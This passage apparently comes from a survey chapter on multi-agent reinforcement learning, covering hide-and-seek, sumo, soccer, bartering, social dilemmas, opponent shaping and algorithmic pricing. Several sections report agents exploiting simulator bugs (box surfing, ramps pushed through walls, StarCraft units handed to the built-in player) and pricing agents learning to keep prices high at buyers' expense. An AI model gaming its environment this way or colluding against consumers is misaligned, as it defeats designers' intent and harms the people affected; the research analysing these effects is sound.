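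Box surfing seems to be both a gap the designers left in the physics and a strategy the agents discovered. An agent brings a box to a locked ramp, climbs the ramp, steps onto the box, then grabs it and steers. Baker and colleagues had expected ramp defence to be the last stage, and OpenAI's post says that the team did not know the environment supported some of the strategies. Box surfing is therefore good evidence that competition can drive a long search for strategies that work, but not that the agents understood how boxes behave outside this simulator.

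Stages 5 and 6 both depend on the flaw, so the experiment demonstrates only four stages that would make sense with ordinary boxes and ramps. Baker and colleagues think the environment is unlikely to produce more than six stages.

The agents found other exploits besides box surfing. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of researchers' accounts of unexpected AI behaviour, describes an early version of the game in which the play area had no boundary. Hiders learned to grab a wall and run backwards forever, keeping it between themselves and the seekers. The researchers stopped this by adding outer walls and a penalty for leaving the area. In another exploit, hiders pushed a ramp into a corner at just the right angle, so that it passed through the wall and out of the game. Removing the ramp this way is as good for the hiders' return as locking it at the edge, so only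 the designers have a reason to consider one a clever defence and the other a bug.

Dharna and colleagues distinguish such cases from flaws in the reward. With a flawed reward, the agent scores well without doing what the designers wanted. In hide-and-seek the reward was reasonable, but the agents exploited gaps in the simulated world. The same happened in early work on the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a set of small battles used to test cooperative agents. Rewards rose during training, but when the researchers watched the games, they saw that the agents had moved their units out of the area where they could control them, which handed the units back to the game's competent built-in player.

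Some unplanned strategies do not exploit a bug. In one variant of hide-and-seek, seekers earned reward by eating food and hiders lost the same amount. Baker and colleagues expected the hiders to build a large fort around the food. Instead, the hiders pushed the motionless seekers into a corner during the preparation phase and walled them in with boxes. This strategy uses ordinary physics and stays within the rules, but it depends on a rule that the designers had introduced for another purpose.

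### What the result depended on

Baker and colleagues plotted three independent training runs of the main experiment. Even if all three went through every stage, the exact interval from the first section, applied to the share of runs that do so, would start at about 29%. The evidence that the stages recur is somewhat stronger than these three runs alone provide, because six stages also appeared in several altered versions of the experiment, including one in which each agent had its own network instead of a shared one.

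The scale of computing mattered a great deal. In a separate test of batch size (the amount of experience used for each update of the network), the standard setup took 34 hours and 132.3 million episodes, or 31.7 billion simulated steps, to reach the fourth stage. That is more than the roughly 110 million episodes reported for the main experiment, so the episode counts are best read as approximate.

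The standard batch held 64,000 short chunks of play. Halving it to 32,000 made little difference to the number of episodes needed, but training with 16,000 or 8,000 never converged. OpenAI's post says only that these runs did not reach the fourth stage within the allotted number of episodes, so they might have reached it with more training.

The agents also depended on a critic that had access to the full state during training. When Baker and colleagues restricted the critic to what the agents could see, the agents never got past the third stage with the same amount of computing.

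Some kinds of variety in the environment were important too. With random walls, all six stages appeared even in one-against-one games with seven boxes of fixed shape. Without walls, games with random team sizes and boxes reached only four stages, and one-against-one games reached two. In some of those, the hiders ran away and used boxes as moving shields. Baker and colleagues conclude that the sequence is fairly robust as long as the environment is randomised. However, removing the walls takes away useful building material as well as variety, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of variety. Fixed walls would separate the two, but they did not list that setting.

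### The transfer tests

If the agents had learned to use tools in any general sense, their training should help with other tasks that involve the same objects. Baker and colleagues tested this with five single-agent tasks. They took agents trained in hide-and-seek, replaced the last layer of the network with a random one, and trained them further on each task. (For object counting, they froze the policy and trained only a small additional network to read its memory.)

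They compared these agents with one that started from random weights and one that had trained in a similar world with count-based exploration, which rewards an agent for reaching situations it has rarely seen.

| Task | What the agent has to do | Result of hide-and-seek training |
|---|---|---|
| Lock and return | Find a box among six rooms, lock it and go back to the start | Slightly better than both alternatives |
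| Sequential lock | Lock four boxes in an order it must discover | Slightly better than both |
| Construction from blueprint | Put boxes on marked sites | Slightly better than both |
| Object counting | Watch boxes disappear behind walls and say how many went each way | Slightly worse than count-based exploration |
| Shelter construction | Build a shelter of boxes around a cylinder | Same final reward as a random start, but slower learning |

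On the first three tasks, the hide-and-seek agents learned faster and ended with a higher reward, but the differences were small. Each comparison used three seeds, except the one on the blueprint task, which used six because its results varied more.

The last row is the most surprising, because agents that had spent hundreds of millions of episodes in a game about building shelters had no advantage when the task was to build one around something else. Baker and colleagues suggest that the agents' skills were "entangled", meaning that the network's ability to arrange boxes was bound up with the rest of what it did in hide-and-seek and could not be applied separately to a new goal. They conjecture that the three better results came from reusing learned features, such as ways of representing where objects are, and that the other two tasks would have required reusing skills.

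A follow-up test supports part of this explanation. Baker and colleagues repeated the transfer tests with policies saved at each of the six stages. On the two building tasks, the stage 1 policy, which had not yet learned to use tools, did about as well as the later ones. The advantage on the blueprint task therefore probably had little to do with tool use. Memory did improve, and the stage 6 policy did 20% better than the stage 1 policy on lock and return. On object counting, however, the stage 1 policy did better than all the alternatives, and the ability disappeared with further training.

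These results weaken the case for citing hide-and-seek as evidence that agents learned tool use in general. The agents learned to use particular objects to win a particular game. Their policy was fairly flexible within that game, and reward fell only gradually with four to six hiders or extra ramps. The transfer tests were arguably harsh, since a skill might remain in the network but be hard to reach after a random layer replaces the last one. OpenAI takes roughly this view in its post, saying that the agents had the latent skill to move objects precisely but could not use it in other contexts after a small amount of extra training.

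### Sumo, soccer and barter

In hide-and-seek and several other experiments, agents developed strategies that were not directly rewarded. The designers gave direct help in every experiment, but in different parts of the setup.

| World | Rewarded | Built in | Learned without its own reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide-and-seek | Hiding or seeing, with a penalty for leaving the area | Grabbing, locking, preparation phase | Shelters, ramp use, box surfing |
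| Sumo wrestling | Winning, and at first also standing and staying near the centre | Bodies, ring and rules of the match | Head-butting, charging, dodging at the edge |
| Soccer | Goals for and against, speed towards the ball, speed of the ball towards the goal | Automatic throw-ins, no collisions between players | Passing, spreading out |
| Fruit market | Eating fruit, with penalties for hunger and movement | A list of possible offers and an automatic exchange | Trading, changing prices, buying to resell |

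The sumo experiment came first. Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017), in *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, trained simulated humanoids and four-legged "ants" to knock each other down or push each other out of a ring. The winner received +1,000 and the loser −1,000, and a draw cost both agents 1,000. A humanoid that cannot stand will never win by accident, so the researchers added a temporary reward for basic movement. At step $t$ of a match that ends at step $T$, an agent received

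$$r_t = \alpha_t s_t + (1-\alpha_t)\,\mathbb{1}[t=T]\,R,$$

where $s_t$ is the movement reward, $R$ is the result of the match, and the indicator $\mathbb{1}[t=T]$ is 1 at the final step and 0 before it. The weight $\alpha_t$ fell to zero over the first 10–15% of training, after which only the result counted.

In one run, humanoids learned to knock opponents over with their heads. In another, one agent learned to charge and its opponent learned to step aside at the edge of the ring. Bansal and colleagues report that different random seeds often led to somewhat different behaviours, so each example is evidence only that that behaviour can occur.

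Bansal and colleagues also tested their explanation by changing the reward. When the movement reward stayed in place throughout training, the sumo agents learned only to stand and move to the centre, and they lost clearly to agents trained with the fading reward. This is good evidence that competition for the final result produced the fighting skills. The evidence is less clear in another of their games, a penalty shootout, where the defender received extra reward for touching the ball and staying on its feet. They added these rewards because they made the defending look more realistic.

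The researchers also report a successful transfer, in which they removed a sumo agent's opponent and pushed the agent with simulated wind. At the weakest force it stayed up for 372 steps on average, compared with 179 for an agent trained only to walk. At the strongest force the averages were 123 and 95. The sumo agent needed no further training, but the new task was close to the old one, since much of sumo is staying upright when pushed, which the walking agent had never had to do.

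In *Emergent Coordination Through Competition*, Liu, Lever and colleagues (2019) simulated soccer matches between teams of two agents with simple round bodies. They trained a population of 32 agents in randomly mixed teams. Each agent's reward was a weighted sum of the terms in the table, and the weights changed during training. When an agent's expected win rate against another fell below 47%, it could be replaced by a copy of a stronger agent, with the copy's settings slightly altered. The weights on the helper rewards therefore depended on match results, and the weight on running towards the ball soon fell.

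Early on, both teammates crowded around the ball. Later they spread out, and passes of more than ten metres became as common as interceptions over that distance. Passes overall did not become more common, so the total count alone would not have shown the change.

Liu and colleagues then set up a test in which a player had the ball, two opponents stood in front of it and a teammate waited on one side. They ran 100 episodes for each side. An early version of the agent completed 0 passes to one side and 31 to the other, and a much later version completed 76 and 56 respectively. They also replaced parts of what an agent observed with other plausible values and measured how much its choice of action changed. The teammate's position came to matter more as training went on, and it mattered more than either opponent's. These results do more to explain the behaviour than footage of a pass does, because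 two players chasing a ball can accidentally produce something that looks like a pass.

The soccer agents are also hard to rank. Among three of the teams used for evaluation, A won or drew 59.7% of its games against B, B 71.1% against C, and C 65.3% against A. Whether a new agent seems better than an earlier one therefore depends on which opponents it plays.

The designers' help is easiest to see in the bartering experiment. In *Emergent Bartering Behaviour in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Johanson, Hughes and colleagues (2022) created a world of apple farmers and banana farmers. An apple farmer harvests apples easily and bananas rarely, but gets a reward of 8 for eating a banana and only 1 for eating an apple. The reverse is true for banana farmers. An agent loses 0.25 for each move, and 1 per step once it has gone 30 steps without eating.

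The reward function has no term for trading, but the agents can choose from 18 ready-made offers, such as one apple for two bananas. When two nearby agents have made compatible offers, the environment swaps the goods automatically, so neither agent can take the other's fruit without giving its own in return.

With this mechanism in place, the agents learned to specialise and trade. When Johanson and colleagues changed how common or how desirable a fruit was, prices mostly moved in the direction that introductory economics predicts. Some agents also began to buy fruit where it was cheap and sell it where it was expensive. On one map with few trees between the two growing areas, the banana farmer that resold the most apples, about 30 per episode, earned 1,289, while two others that resold none earned 941 and 927.

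Trade disappeared when Johanson and colleagues removed the hunger penalty, even though trained agents almost never incurred it. Early in training, the penalty had encouraged agents to harvest the fruit they were good at producing and carry some of it, so they had something to offer when they tried the trading actions. An older learning algorithm, A2C, also failed in this world, and half of the 16 agents it trained never did better than an agent that stands still and starves.

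The automatic exchange was just as important. When agents instead had to drop fruit and pick it up, they learned not to give anything away, according to the summary in *Emergent Resource Exchange and Tolerated Theft Behavior using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023). Johanson and colleagues likewise say their agents did not trade rationally under simpler or more open-ended mechanisms. The experiment therefore shows that agents can learn what to trade and at what price once a safe way to trade exists, but it does not show them inventing exchange.

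### Successors in 2026

Two recent projects revisit these games. One studies hide-and-seek with far less training, and the other uses self-play and measures how well the learned skills can be reused.

*AgentGarten* (2026) describes a version of hide-and-seek with one hider and one seeker, both run by a pretrained AI model. The hider arranges the scene and then hands over to the seeker. The agents see only generated first-person images and act by writing short Python programs. After each round of five games, each side reviews its attempts and adds written lessons to a "playbook" that it uses in the next round. Hiders built shelters by round 4 (within 20 games), and seekers used ramps to cross walls by round 10 (within 50 games). In 2019, the corresponding strategies took about 25 million and 100 million episodes.

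The abstract of *AgentGarten* presents this as a substantial gain in learning efficiency. The main text qualifies this, noting that the numbers are not a direct ratio because the 2019 agents started from random weights, while the *AgentGarten* agents started with knowledge of objects, tools and geometry. The comparison also leaves out the resources used for pretraining. The pretraining data may well have included descriptions of the original experiment, whose shelters and ramps have been public since 2019. If so, the agents had to work out how to carry out a known idea rather than discover it, though this is still difficult from images alone.

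The evidence comes from one recorded run, and the comparison covers only two of the six stages. *AgentGarten* therefore shows that pretrained agents can reach two familiar milestones in very few games, but not that the full sequence of strategies and counterstrategies can arise from scratch with less computation.

Rho, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Game-Guided Skill Discovery Through Self-Play for Playable Agent Control*, address the problem of entangled skills directly. Their agents learn sumo, fencing, air hockey or boxing by self-play, with control split between two networks. The upper network sees the whole game and picks one of five or six skills every ten steps. The lower network turns that skill into movements and sees only its own body, so a skill cannot depend directly on what the opponent is doing. The lower network's reward is

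$$r^{\text{low}} = r^{\text{game}} + \lambda \log q(z \mid s),$$

where $q(z \mid s)$ is the probability that a third network assigns to the chosen skill $z$ after observing the body's state $s$, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this term. The lower network thus earns more when its skills are easy to tell apart. Having distinct skills was therefore something the designers rewarded, while the content of the skills came mostly from the game.

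After training, people replaced the upper network and chose the skills by hand. They steered the agents through mazes and used them to push a cube, tasks that were not part of the games, without training them further. The success rate was at least 84% on each of the three tasks, in a different simulator from the one used for training. This is a more convincing case of reuse than the hide-and-seek tests, but the study was small, with five participants, two of whom co-wrote the paper, making five attempts each per task.

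The people also did all the planning, so the result shows that the movements can be reused, but not whether an agent would know when to use them. Rho and colleagues trained each game three times and found that useful behaviours such as walking and striking recurred across seeds, but they do not report an arms race that developed in stages, as it did in hide-and-seek. They add that agents learn only the skills their game requires, so a policy trained on boxing is unlikely to handle objects well with its fingers.

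## Experiments on cooperation and conflict between self-interested agents

Without the automatic exchange, the farmers in the bartering experiment gave nothing away, although both sides would have gained from trade. This is a social dilemma. Researchers usually study such dilemmas in small games, which take little compute to rerun under changed conditions, such as scarcer food.

### From a single choice to a policy

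In the simplest dilemmas, two agents each choose once between cooperating and defecting. Each gets $R$ if both cooperate and $P$ if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $T$ and the cooperator gets $S$. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, call the game a social dilemma if

- $R > P$ and $R > S$, so mutual cooperation is better than mutual defection and better than being exploited;
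- $2R > T + S$, so it is also better than taking turns at exploiting each other;
- $T > R$ (greed) or $P > S$ (fear), so an agent has some reason to defect.

Three well-known games meet these conditions in different ways:

| Game | Both cooperate ($R$) | Both defect ($P$) | Cooperate alone ($S$) | Defect alone ($T$) | Reason to defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicken | 3 | 0 | 1 | 4 | Greed |
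| Stag Hunt | 4 | 1 | 0 | 3 | Fear |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 | Both |

Real dilemmas rarely come down to one choice. A fishing crew spares the stock through many decisions over a season, and it can be more or less strict about it. Leibo and colleagues therefore treat cooperation as a property of a whole policy. They pick a measure of behaviour, such as how often an agent attacks, and set two thresholds. Policies below the lower threshold count as cooperative, those above the upper one as defecting, and those in between as neither. They then let policies of both kinds play each other and use the average returns as the payoffs $R$, $P$, $S$ and $T$. If these payoffs meet the conditions above, the game is a sequential social dilemma.

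### Gathering and Wolfpack

In Gathering, two players collect apples on a grid for 1,000 steps. An apple gives a reward of 1 and grows back after a fixed time. Players can fire a beam, and a player hit twice is out of the game for a while. Hitting the other player earns no reward, so the only reason to do it is to have the apples to oneself.

Leibo and colleagues varied how fast the apples grew back and how long a hit player stayed out. In each setting they trained two independent learners for 40 million steps and measured how often the agents fired while both were in the game. The agents were more aggressive when apples were scarcer or when a hit removed the rival for longer. If apples grew back faster than one player could collect them, the agents had no reason to fight and did not learn to.

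In Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey. When one of them touches it, every wolf within a certain distance receives a reward, which is higher if both are there. Leibo and colleagues found that raising either this bonus for hunting together or the distance led to more joint captures. Some wolves cooperated by meeting first and then hunting together, while others found the prey and waited for their partner.

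Changing the learners instead of the world gave a more surprising result:

| Change to the learners | Aggression in Gathering | Lone hunting in Wolfpack |
|---|---|---|
| Later rewards count for more | More | More |
| Larger store of past experience to learn from | Less | Less |
| Larger neural network | More | Less |

Leibo and colleagues found that agents with larger networks defected more in Gathering but cooperated more in Wolfpack. They explain that a larger network helps agents learn whichever behaviour is harder. In Gathering that is defection, because an aggressive player has to aim at a moving rival, while a peaceful one can nearly ignore it. In Wolfpack it is cooperation, because hunting together requires coordination that hunting alone does not. No one could have predicted this difference from the payoffs alone, since both games contain Prisoner's Dilemmas. The explanation is plausible,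 but it rests on a comparison of two network sizes, not on a direct measure of difficulty.

### Learning that anticipates the other's learning

The agents in Gathering and Wolfpack treat each other as part of the environment. An agent could instead account for how its behaviour affects what the other agent learns. The best-known method that does this is LOLA, which Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*.

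Let $\theta^1$ and $\theta^2$ be the parameters of the two agents' policies, and $V^1$ and $V^2$ their expected returns. An ordinary ("naive") learner changes its parameters by $\delta \nabla_{\theta^1} V^1$, where $\delta$ is a step size. This step would raise its return if the opponent stayed the same. A LOLA agent assumes that the opponent is about to take a naive step of its own, $\Delta\theta^2 = \eta \nabla_{\theta^2} V^2$, and tries to maximise its return after that step. For small steps,

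$$V^1(\theta^1, \theta^2 + \Delta\theta^2) \approx V^1(\theta^1, \theta^2) + (\Delta\theta^2)^{\top} \nabla_{\theta^2} V^1.$$

The opponent's step $\Delta\theta^2$ depends on $\theta^1$. Differentiating with respect to $\theta^1$, while treating the last factor as fixed, gives the LOLA update:

$$\Delta\theta^1 = \delta\, \nabla_{\theta^1} V^1 + \delta\eta\, \big(\nabla_{\theta^2} V^1\big)^{\top} \nabla_{\theta^1} \nabla_{\theta^2} V^2.$$

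The added term combines how much the opponent's policy affects agent 1's return with how agent 1's policy changes the direction in which the opponent learns. It pushes agent 1 towards behaviour that makes the opponent's next learning update benefit agent 1. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, that means rewarding cooperation and answering defection with defection, so that the opponent gains by learning to cooperate.

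Foerster and colleagues compared naive learners, which ignore the other agent's learning, with LOLA agents, which account for how their own policy affects the other's next update. The agents played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma that pays −1 each for mutual cooperation and −2 each for mutual defection. A policy consisted of five numbers: the probability of cooperating in the first round and after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. Over 50 training runs, pairs of naive learners averaged −1.98 per round and pairs of LOLA agents −1.06. The LOLA agents mostly learned tit-for-tat, cooperating first and then copying the other's last move. When they had to estimate the gradients from sampled games, they averaged −1.17.

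A selfish agent also has a reason to adopt LOLA. Against a naive learner, a LOLA agent earned −1.28 and its opponent −1.54, while two naive learners playing each other earned −1.99 each.

The result was weaker in the Coin Game, where a red and a blue agent collect coins on a grid. An agent gets 1 point for any coin it takes, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2. Naive learners took coins regardless of colour. When LOLA agents could read each other's parameters, about 80% of the coins they took were their own colour. When they had to infer each other's policies from actions, the figure fell to about 60%, not far above the 50% expected from ignoring colour.

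LOLA also assumes that the other agent is a naive learner, which is false when both agents use LOLA. *COLA* (2022) calls their behaviour "arrogant", since each agent expects to influence the other without having to adapt itself. Reciprocity is therefore well supported for two LOLA agents with very simple policies and access to each other's parameters, and less well supported in other settings.

A recent successor, DUOS, needs no such access. In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to serve as the agent's learning rule. After each 20-round match, the network adjusts the agent's policy based on the agent's own record of play. Against a naive learner in the Prisoner's Dilemma, DUOS ended up cooperating in 16.4% of rounds while its opponent cooperated in 92.9%. When the researchers replayed the matches with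 DUOS fixed at its final policy from the start, the naive learner cooperated in only 14.1%. This is good evidence that the opponent was responding to how DUOS changed over time, not just to its final strategy.

DUOS reached mutual cooperation in 93.4% of rounds with copies of itself. This is weaker evidence that agents cooperate out of self-interest, because each agent's score was the average of both returns when copies trained together. In the Coin Game, DUOS learned a rule almost identical to ordinary learning. Lee and colleagues also ran a tournament, in which LOLA with inferred opponents came second of nine methods in the Prisoner's Dilemma. They excluded two other published methods that failed their reproduction checks.

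### Inferring the partner's strategy during play

Agents may not need a special learning rule to cooperate. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained agents to play episodes of 100 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, with memory of the whole current episode. Each agent played half of its episodes against another learner and half against a randomly drawn fixed strategy. It had to infer which kind of partner it had from the partner's moves. Trained this way, the learners came to cooperate with each other.

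Weis and colleagues then varied the suspected causes. Agents learned to defect when the researchers either told them at the start whom they were facing or trained them only against another learner. All the results come from 10 seeds per condition.

They also tested their explanation step by step:

1. An agent trained only against random fixed strategies learned to identify its partner's strategy and switch to the best reply within the episode.
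2. The researchers froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort it, which means playing so that the other's best reply is to cooperate while the extorter keeps the larger share.
3. Two such extorters, trained against each other, pushed each other towards cooperation.

This is stronger support for an explanation than most demonstrations provide, since each step is an experiment of its own. It still concerns one game and small networks. Weis and colleagues suggest that the mechanism could carry over to large pretrained models, which also adapt to what they have seen in a conversation, but they did not test any. (If language models cooperated in such a dilemma, imitation would again be hard to rule out.)

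### Reputation in larger groups

Tit-for-tat works between two agents that meet repeatedly. In a larger group, an agent often faces others it hardly knows, and people in that situation rely on reputation. *Learning to Cooperate with Emergent Reputation via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Song, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents COOPER, a method by which agents learn how to judge others and how to act on those judgements.

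Each COOPER agent keeps a score between −1 and 1 for every other agent and shares its scores with its neighbours in a social network. One part of the agent learns to combine its neighbours' scores with its own, another learns to revise a partner's score after they have played, and a third learns to choose actions. All three learn from the game's rewards, so the agents aren't told in advance that a high score is good. In the main game, an agent that helps its partner loses 0.3 in reward, and the partner gains 0.5.

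Song and colleagues compared three kinds of network. Cooperation was highest in scale-free networks, where a few hubs have many links. Small-world networks, with mostly local links and a few long ones, came next, and networks in which everyone is linked to everyone came last. The other conditions, all on scale-free networks, made a large difference too:

| Condition | Share of cooperative choices |
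|---|---|
| 10 agents, all scores start at 0, honest gossip | 0.726 |
| 30 agents | 0.398 |
| 60 agents | 0.336 |
| 10 agents, all scores start at −1 | 0.56 |
| 10 agents, random starting scores | 0.48 |
| 10 agents, all scores start at 1 | 0.38 |
| 10 agents that may misreport scores | 0.47 |

Song and colleagues suspect that cooperation falls in larger groups because gossip takes longer to spread. The average distance between two agents grows from about 1.6 links with 10 agents to about 3 with 60. But the larger groups may also have needed more training, because every group trained for the same number of steps even though episodes were six times as long with 60 agents as with 10. The starting scores affect cooperation almost as much as group size does, so the headline figure of 0.726 seems rather fragile.

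It is also doubtful whether the agents always learned something that deserves to be called reputation. For the fully connected network, Song and colleagues explain the learned rule with two agents. An agent cooperates if its score for the partner is above −0.3 and defects if it is below −0.6. It lowers that score by about 1 when it cooperates and raises it by about 1 when it defects. If both scores start at 0, both agents cooperate and earn 0.2 each. Both scores then fall to −1, so both agents defect and earn nothing, and the scores return to 0. The agents repeat this cycle forever and earn half of what they would if they always cooperated.

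Song and colleagues call this policy a Nash equilibrium because a single defection gains nothing. The defector gets 0.5 at once and loses 0.3 at the next step, which averages to the same 0.1 per step as cooperating. But an agent that always defects would do better. Under the stated rule, its partner cooperates at every second step whatever the defector does, so the defector averages 0.25 per step. The score in this example depends on the judge's own last move, not on how the partner behaved.

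### Sellers that learn to keep prices high

Competing sellers face a social dilemma as well, except that their cooperation harms the buyers. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, studied it with simple learning agents. In the basic version, two sellers set their prices simultaneously in every period. Seller $i$ sells

$$q_i = \frac{e^{(2-p_i)/0.25}}{e^{(2-p_1)/0.25} + e^{(2-p_2)/0.25} + 1}$$

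at price $p_i$, and earns $(p_i - 1)\,q_i$, because each unit costs 1 to make. In a single period, the Nash equilibrium is a price of about 1.473, the competitive price. The sellers' joint profit is highest at about 1.925, the monopoly price. If both charge the monopoly price, each earns about 0.34, and if both charge the competitive price, each earns about 0.22. If they charge one each, the cheaper seller earns 0.37 and the dearer one 0.12. These payoffs form a Prisoner's Dilemma.

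Calvano and colleagues found that two sellers using Q-learning consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price without communicating. Each seller kept a table of estimated values for 15 prices in each of 225 situations, one for every pair of prices the two could have charged in the previous period. The sellers tried random prices often at first and then less and less. When the researchers forced one seller to cut its price for a single period, the other cut its price too, and both then gradually returned to the high price. The researchers interpreted this as punishment followed by a return to cooperation, which would make the high prices a form of collusion.

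Critics have traced above-competitive prices to the way the simulated sellers learn. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, 2026) describes earlier work by Asker and colleagues, in which sellers ignored future periods. Prices fell to the competitive level once these sellers also updated their estimates for prices they had not charged. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also found that, with the same amount of training, increasing the number of available prices from 15 to 200 reduced the average price from 64% to 23% of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price.

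Another objection, made in *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (2025), is that the sellers reduce their random exploration in step with each other, and that they explore for free because the researchers only evaluate what happens afterwards. A real firm would lose money on every odd price it tried. A third objection is that the sellers needed about a million periods, which would take about 114 years at one price change per hour.

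In a 2023 paper, Calvano and colleagues accepted that some learned high prices are spurious, for instance when sellers start with overly optimistic estimates. They maintained that the high prices they found were genuine, because the sellers responded to price cuts and the outcome depended on how much the sellers valued future profits.

*Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026) addresses the objection about time. Frick replaced the tables with neural networks, which can apply what they learn about one price to similar prices. In 100 runs, these sellers reached high prices within 50,000 periods, or about six years of hourly changes. But on average they gained only about 30% of the difference between competitive and monopoly profits, compared with about 85% for the original sellers.

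A one-period price cut was unprofitable in 36% of Frick's tests. This figure is hard to interpret as the share of cases in which sellers had learned to punish price cuts, because it was 41% after 10,000 periods, when prices were still close to competitive and a seller had little to gain from cutting them. Frick shows that high prices can develop much faster than critics assumed, but the evidence that sellers reliably learn to defend those prices is weaker.

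### Do the sellers punish price cuts?

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso have tested the original explanation most thoroughly so far. They trained 1,024 independent pairs of Q-learning sellers, far more runs than in most multi-agent studies, and confirmed the basic findings. Prices were 67% of the way to the monopoly price. After a forced one-period price cut, prices returned to their earlier pattern in 98% of pairs, and the cut was not profitable in 92%. They then stopped all learning and examined the finished policies.

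| Test | Expected if sellers punish cuts to protect high prices | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Force one seller to raise its price | No clear reason to retaliate | The rival cut its price in 960 of 1,024 pairs |
| Pair sellers from different training runs | High prices survive | The share of the distance covered fell from 67% to 13% |
| Pair a seller with a program that cooperates until undercut, then punishes forever | The seller keeps cooperating | 77% of sellers undercut it within four periods |
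| Compute the most profitable way to deviate | No gain | An average gain of 17.5% |

Much of this happens because, once learning stops, the finished tables map each pair of prices to exactly one next pair, so the sellers must eventually repeat a cycle. In 914 of the 1,024 pairs of sellers, every starting point led to the same cycle, so prices would recover from any disturbance with or without punishment. The tables were large enough to hold a real punishment rule, since Lopes de Moraes and De Losso wrote two by hand that worked, but the sellers hadn't learned one.

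The gain of 17.5% is consistent with Calvano and colleagues' report that in about half of their runs neither seller could gain by deviating for one step. The profitable plans take several steps, and the sellers never tried them. The gain also depends partly on training length, and its average fell to 10.4% when Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained five pairs by the original stopping rule.

Calvano and colleagues also paired sellers from different runs, but with learning switched on. Profits collapsed at first and then partly recovered over tens of thousands of periods. High prices can therefore form again with a new competitor, although what the sellers learned earlier does not seem to help. This matters in practice because *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) considers Q-learning too slow to learn in a live market, so a firm would have to train its software in advance and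 then use it against a competitor it had not trained with.

So sellers that use tables reliably charge high prices in this model, but they do not deter a competitor that plans ahead. It is still unknown whether sellers with neural networks learn proper punishments, and Frick's tests cannot settle this because they only cover deviations of one period.

### From the model to people and markets

All these experiments share an advantage over a showcase: by changing one condition and retraining, researchers can find out what makes agents fight, cooperate or raise prices within a model. Pant and Yu (2026), in *Coopetition-Gym v1*, built a platform for doing this systematically. It keeps the payoffs of a game separate from the rewards that the agents learn from, so that researchers can make agents more or less selfish without changing the game. They trained 16 learning methods in 20 environments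 under every reward setting, with seven seeds each. (Melting Pot, a better-known collection of social games, puts more weight on how agents fare with unfamiliar partners.)

A causal result inside a model does not show that people or firms behave the same way. Leibo and colleagues say that their agents can represent at most the part of human cooperation that comes from habit rather than deliberate thought. Pant and Yu fitted four environments to business relationships such as the Renault-Nissan alliance, and report matches of 82% to 98% with the historical record. Such a match shows that the model can reproduce a known case, but not that the companies made their decisions the way the agents do.

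Many firms may not use anything like Q-learning. According to *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026), firms often just estimate demand from their own past prices and sales, then choose the most profitable price without considering their competitors. The paper proves that this can also lead to prices above the competitive level if the firms start by trying sufficiently similar prices, even though they neither coordinate with nor punish each other. *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (2026), which also studies sellers that ignore their rivals' prices, cites another way prices can end up above that level, in which the sellers share one AI model.

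The best-known field evidence comes from German petrol stations. As Frick reports, Assad and colleagues found that average margins rose by almost a third when nearby competitors both adopted pricing algorithms, and did not change significantly when only one did. The increase took a couple of years. This fits the simulations in that high prices required software on both sides. But we cannot tell from margins alone whether the software punishes price cuts, never tries them, or ignores competitors.

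## Opponents and tests built to find failures

The pricing agents in the previous section seemed to defend their high prices until Lopes de Moraes and De Losso froze them and worked out the most profitable way to undercut them. Researchers can test game-playing agents the same way, by freezing a trained policy and searching for a strategy that beats it. Policies with excellent records often do badly in these tests.

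### Exploitability

For a policy $\pi$ in a two-player zero-sum game, exploitability (the most that any opponent could gain against it) is

$$E(\pi) = \max_{\pi'} U(\pi', \pi) - v,$$

where $U(\pi', \pi)$ is the average return of an opponent that plays $\pi'$ against $\pi$, and $v$ is what that opponent would get if both sides played perfectly. If the exploitability is zero, no opponent can do better against the policy than against a perfect player.

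Rock-paper-scissors has $v = 0$ when a win scores 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0. Suppose a policy plays rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. An opponent that always plays paper wins half the games, loses a quarter and draws the rest, so it gains 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 per game. No other opponent gains more, so the policy's exploitability is 0.25.

| Opponent | Policy's average result per game |
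|---|---|
| A copy of itself | 0 |
| Always rock | 0 |
| Always paper | −0.25 |
| Always scissors | +0.25 |

In rock-paper-scissors, every policy averages zero against a copy of itself, because whatever one copy wins the other loses. This is true even of a policy that always plays rock, so the score can't be used to detect that policy's weakness.

A rating can hide the weakness too, since it averages over whoever happens to play. Imagine a pool of 100 opponents, of which 60 always play scissors, 30 always play rock and 10 always play paper. The policy earns (60 × 0.25 − 10 × 0.25)/100 = 0.125 per game against this pool, which is a good record, but its exploitability is still 0.25. (OpenAI Five's 99% win rate in its public Arena was also an average of this kind.)

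An opponent can reveal a weakness without being a good player. In rock-paper-scissors, always playing paper beats a rock-heavy policy but loses every game to an opponent that always plays scissors. The rock-heavy policy beats that opponent, so the three can't be ranked from best to worst.

Large games have too many possible replies to a policy to check them all, so researchers use an adversarial policy, an agent trained only to beat one fixed opponent, as Littman did with his soccer challengers in 1994. Because the opponent doesn't change, ordinary single-agent learning methods apply. The attacker's gain is a lower bound on the opponent's exploitability. If the attacker fails, the opponent's policy may be sound, or the attacker may have learned badly.

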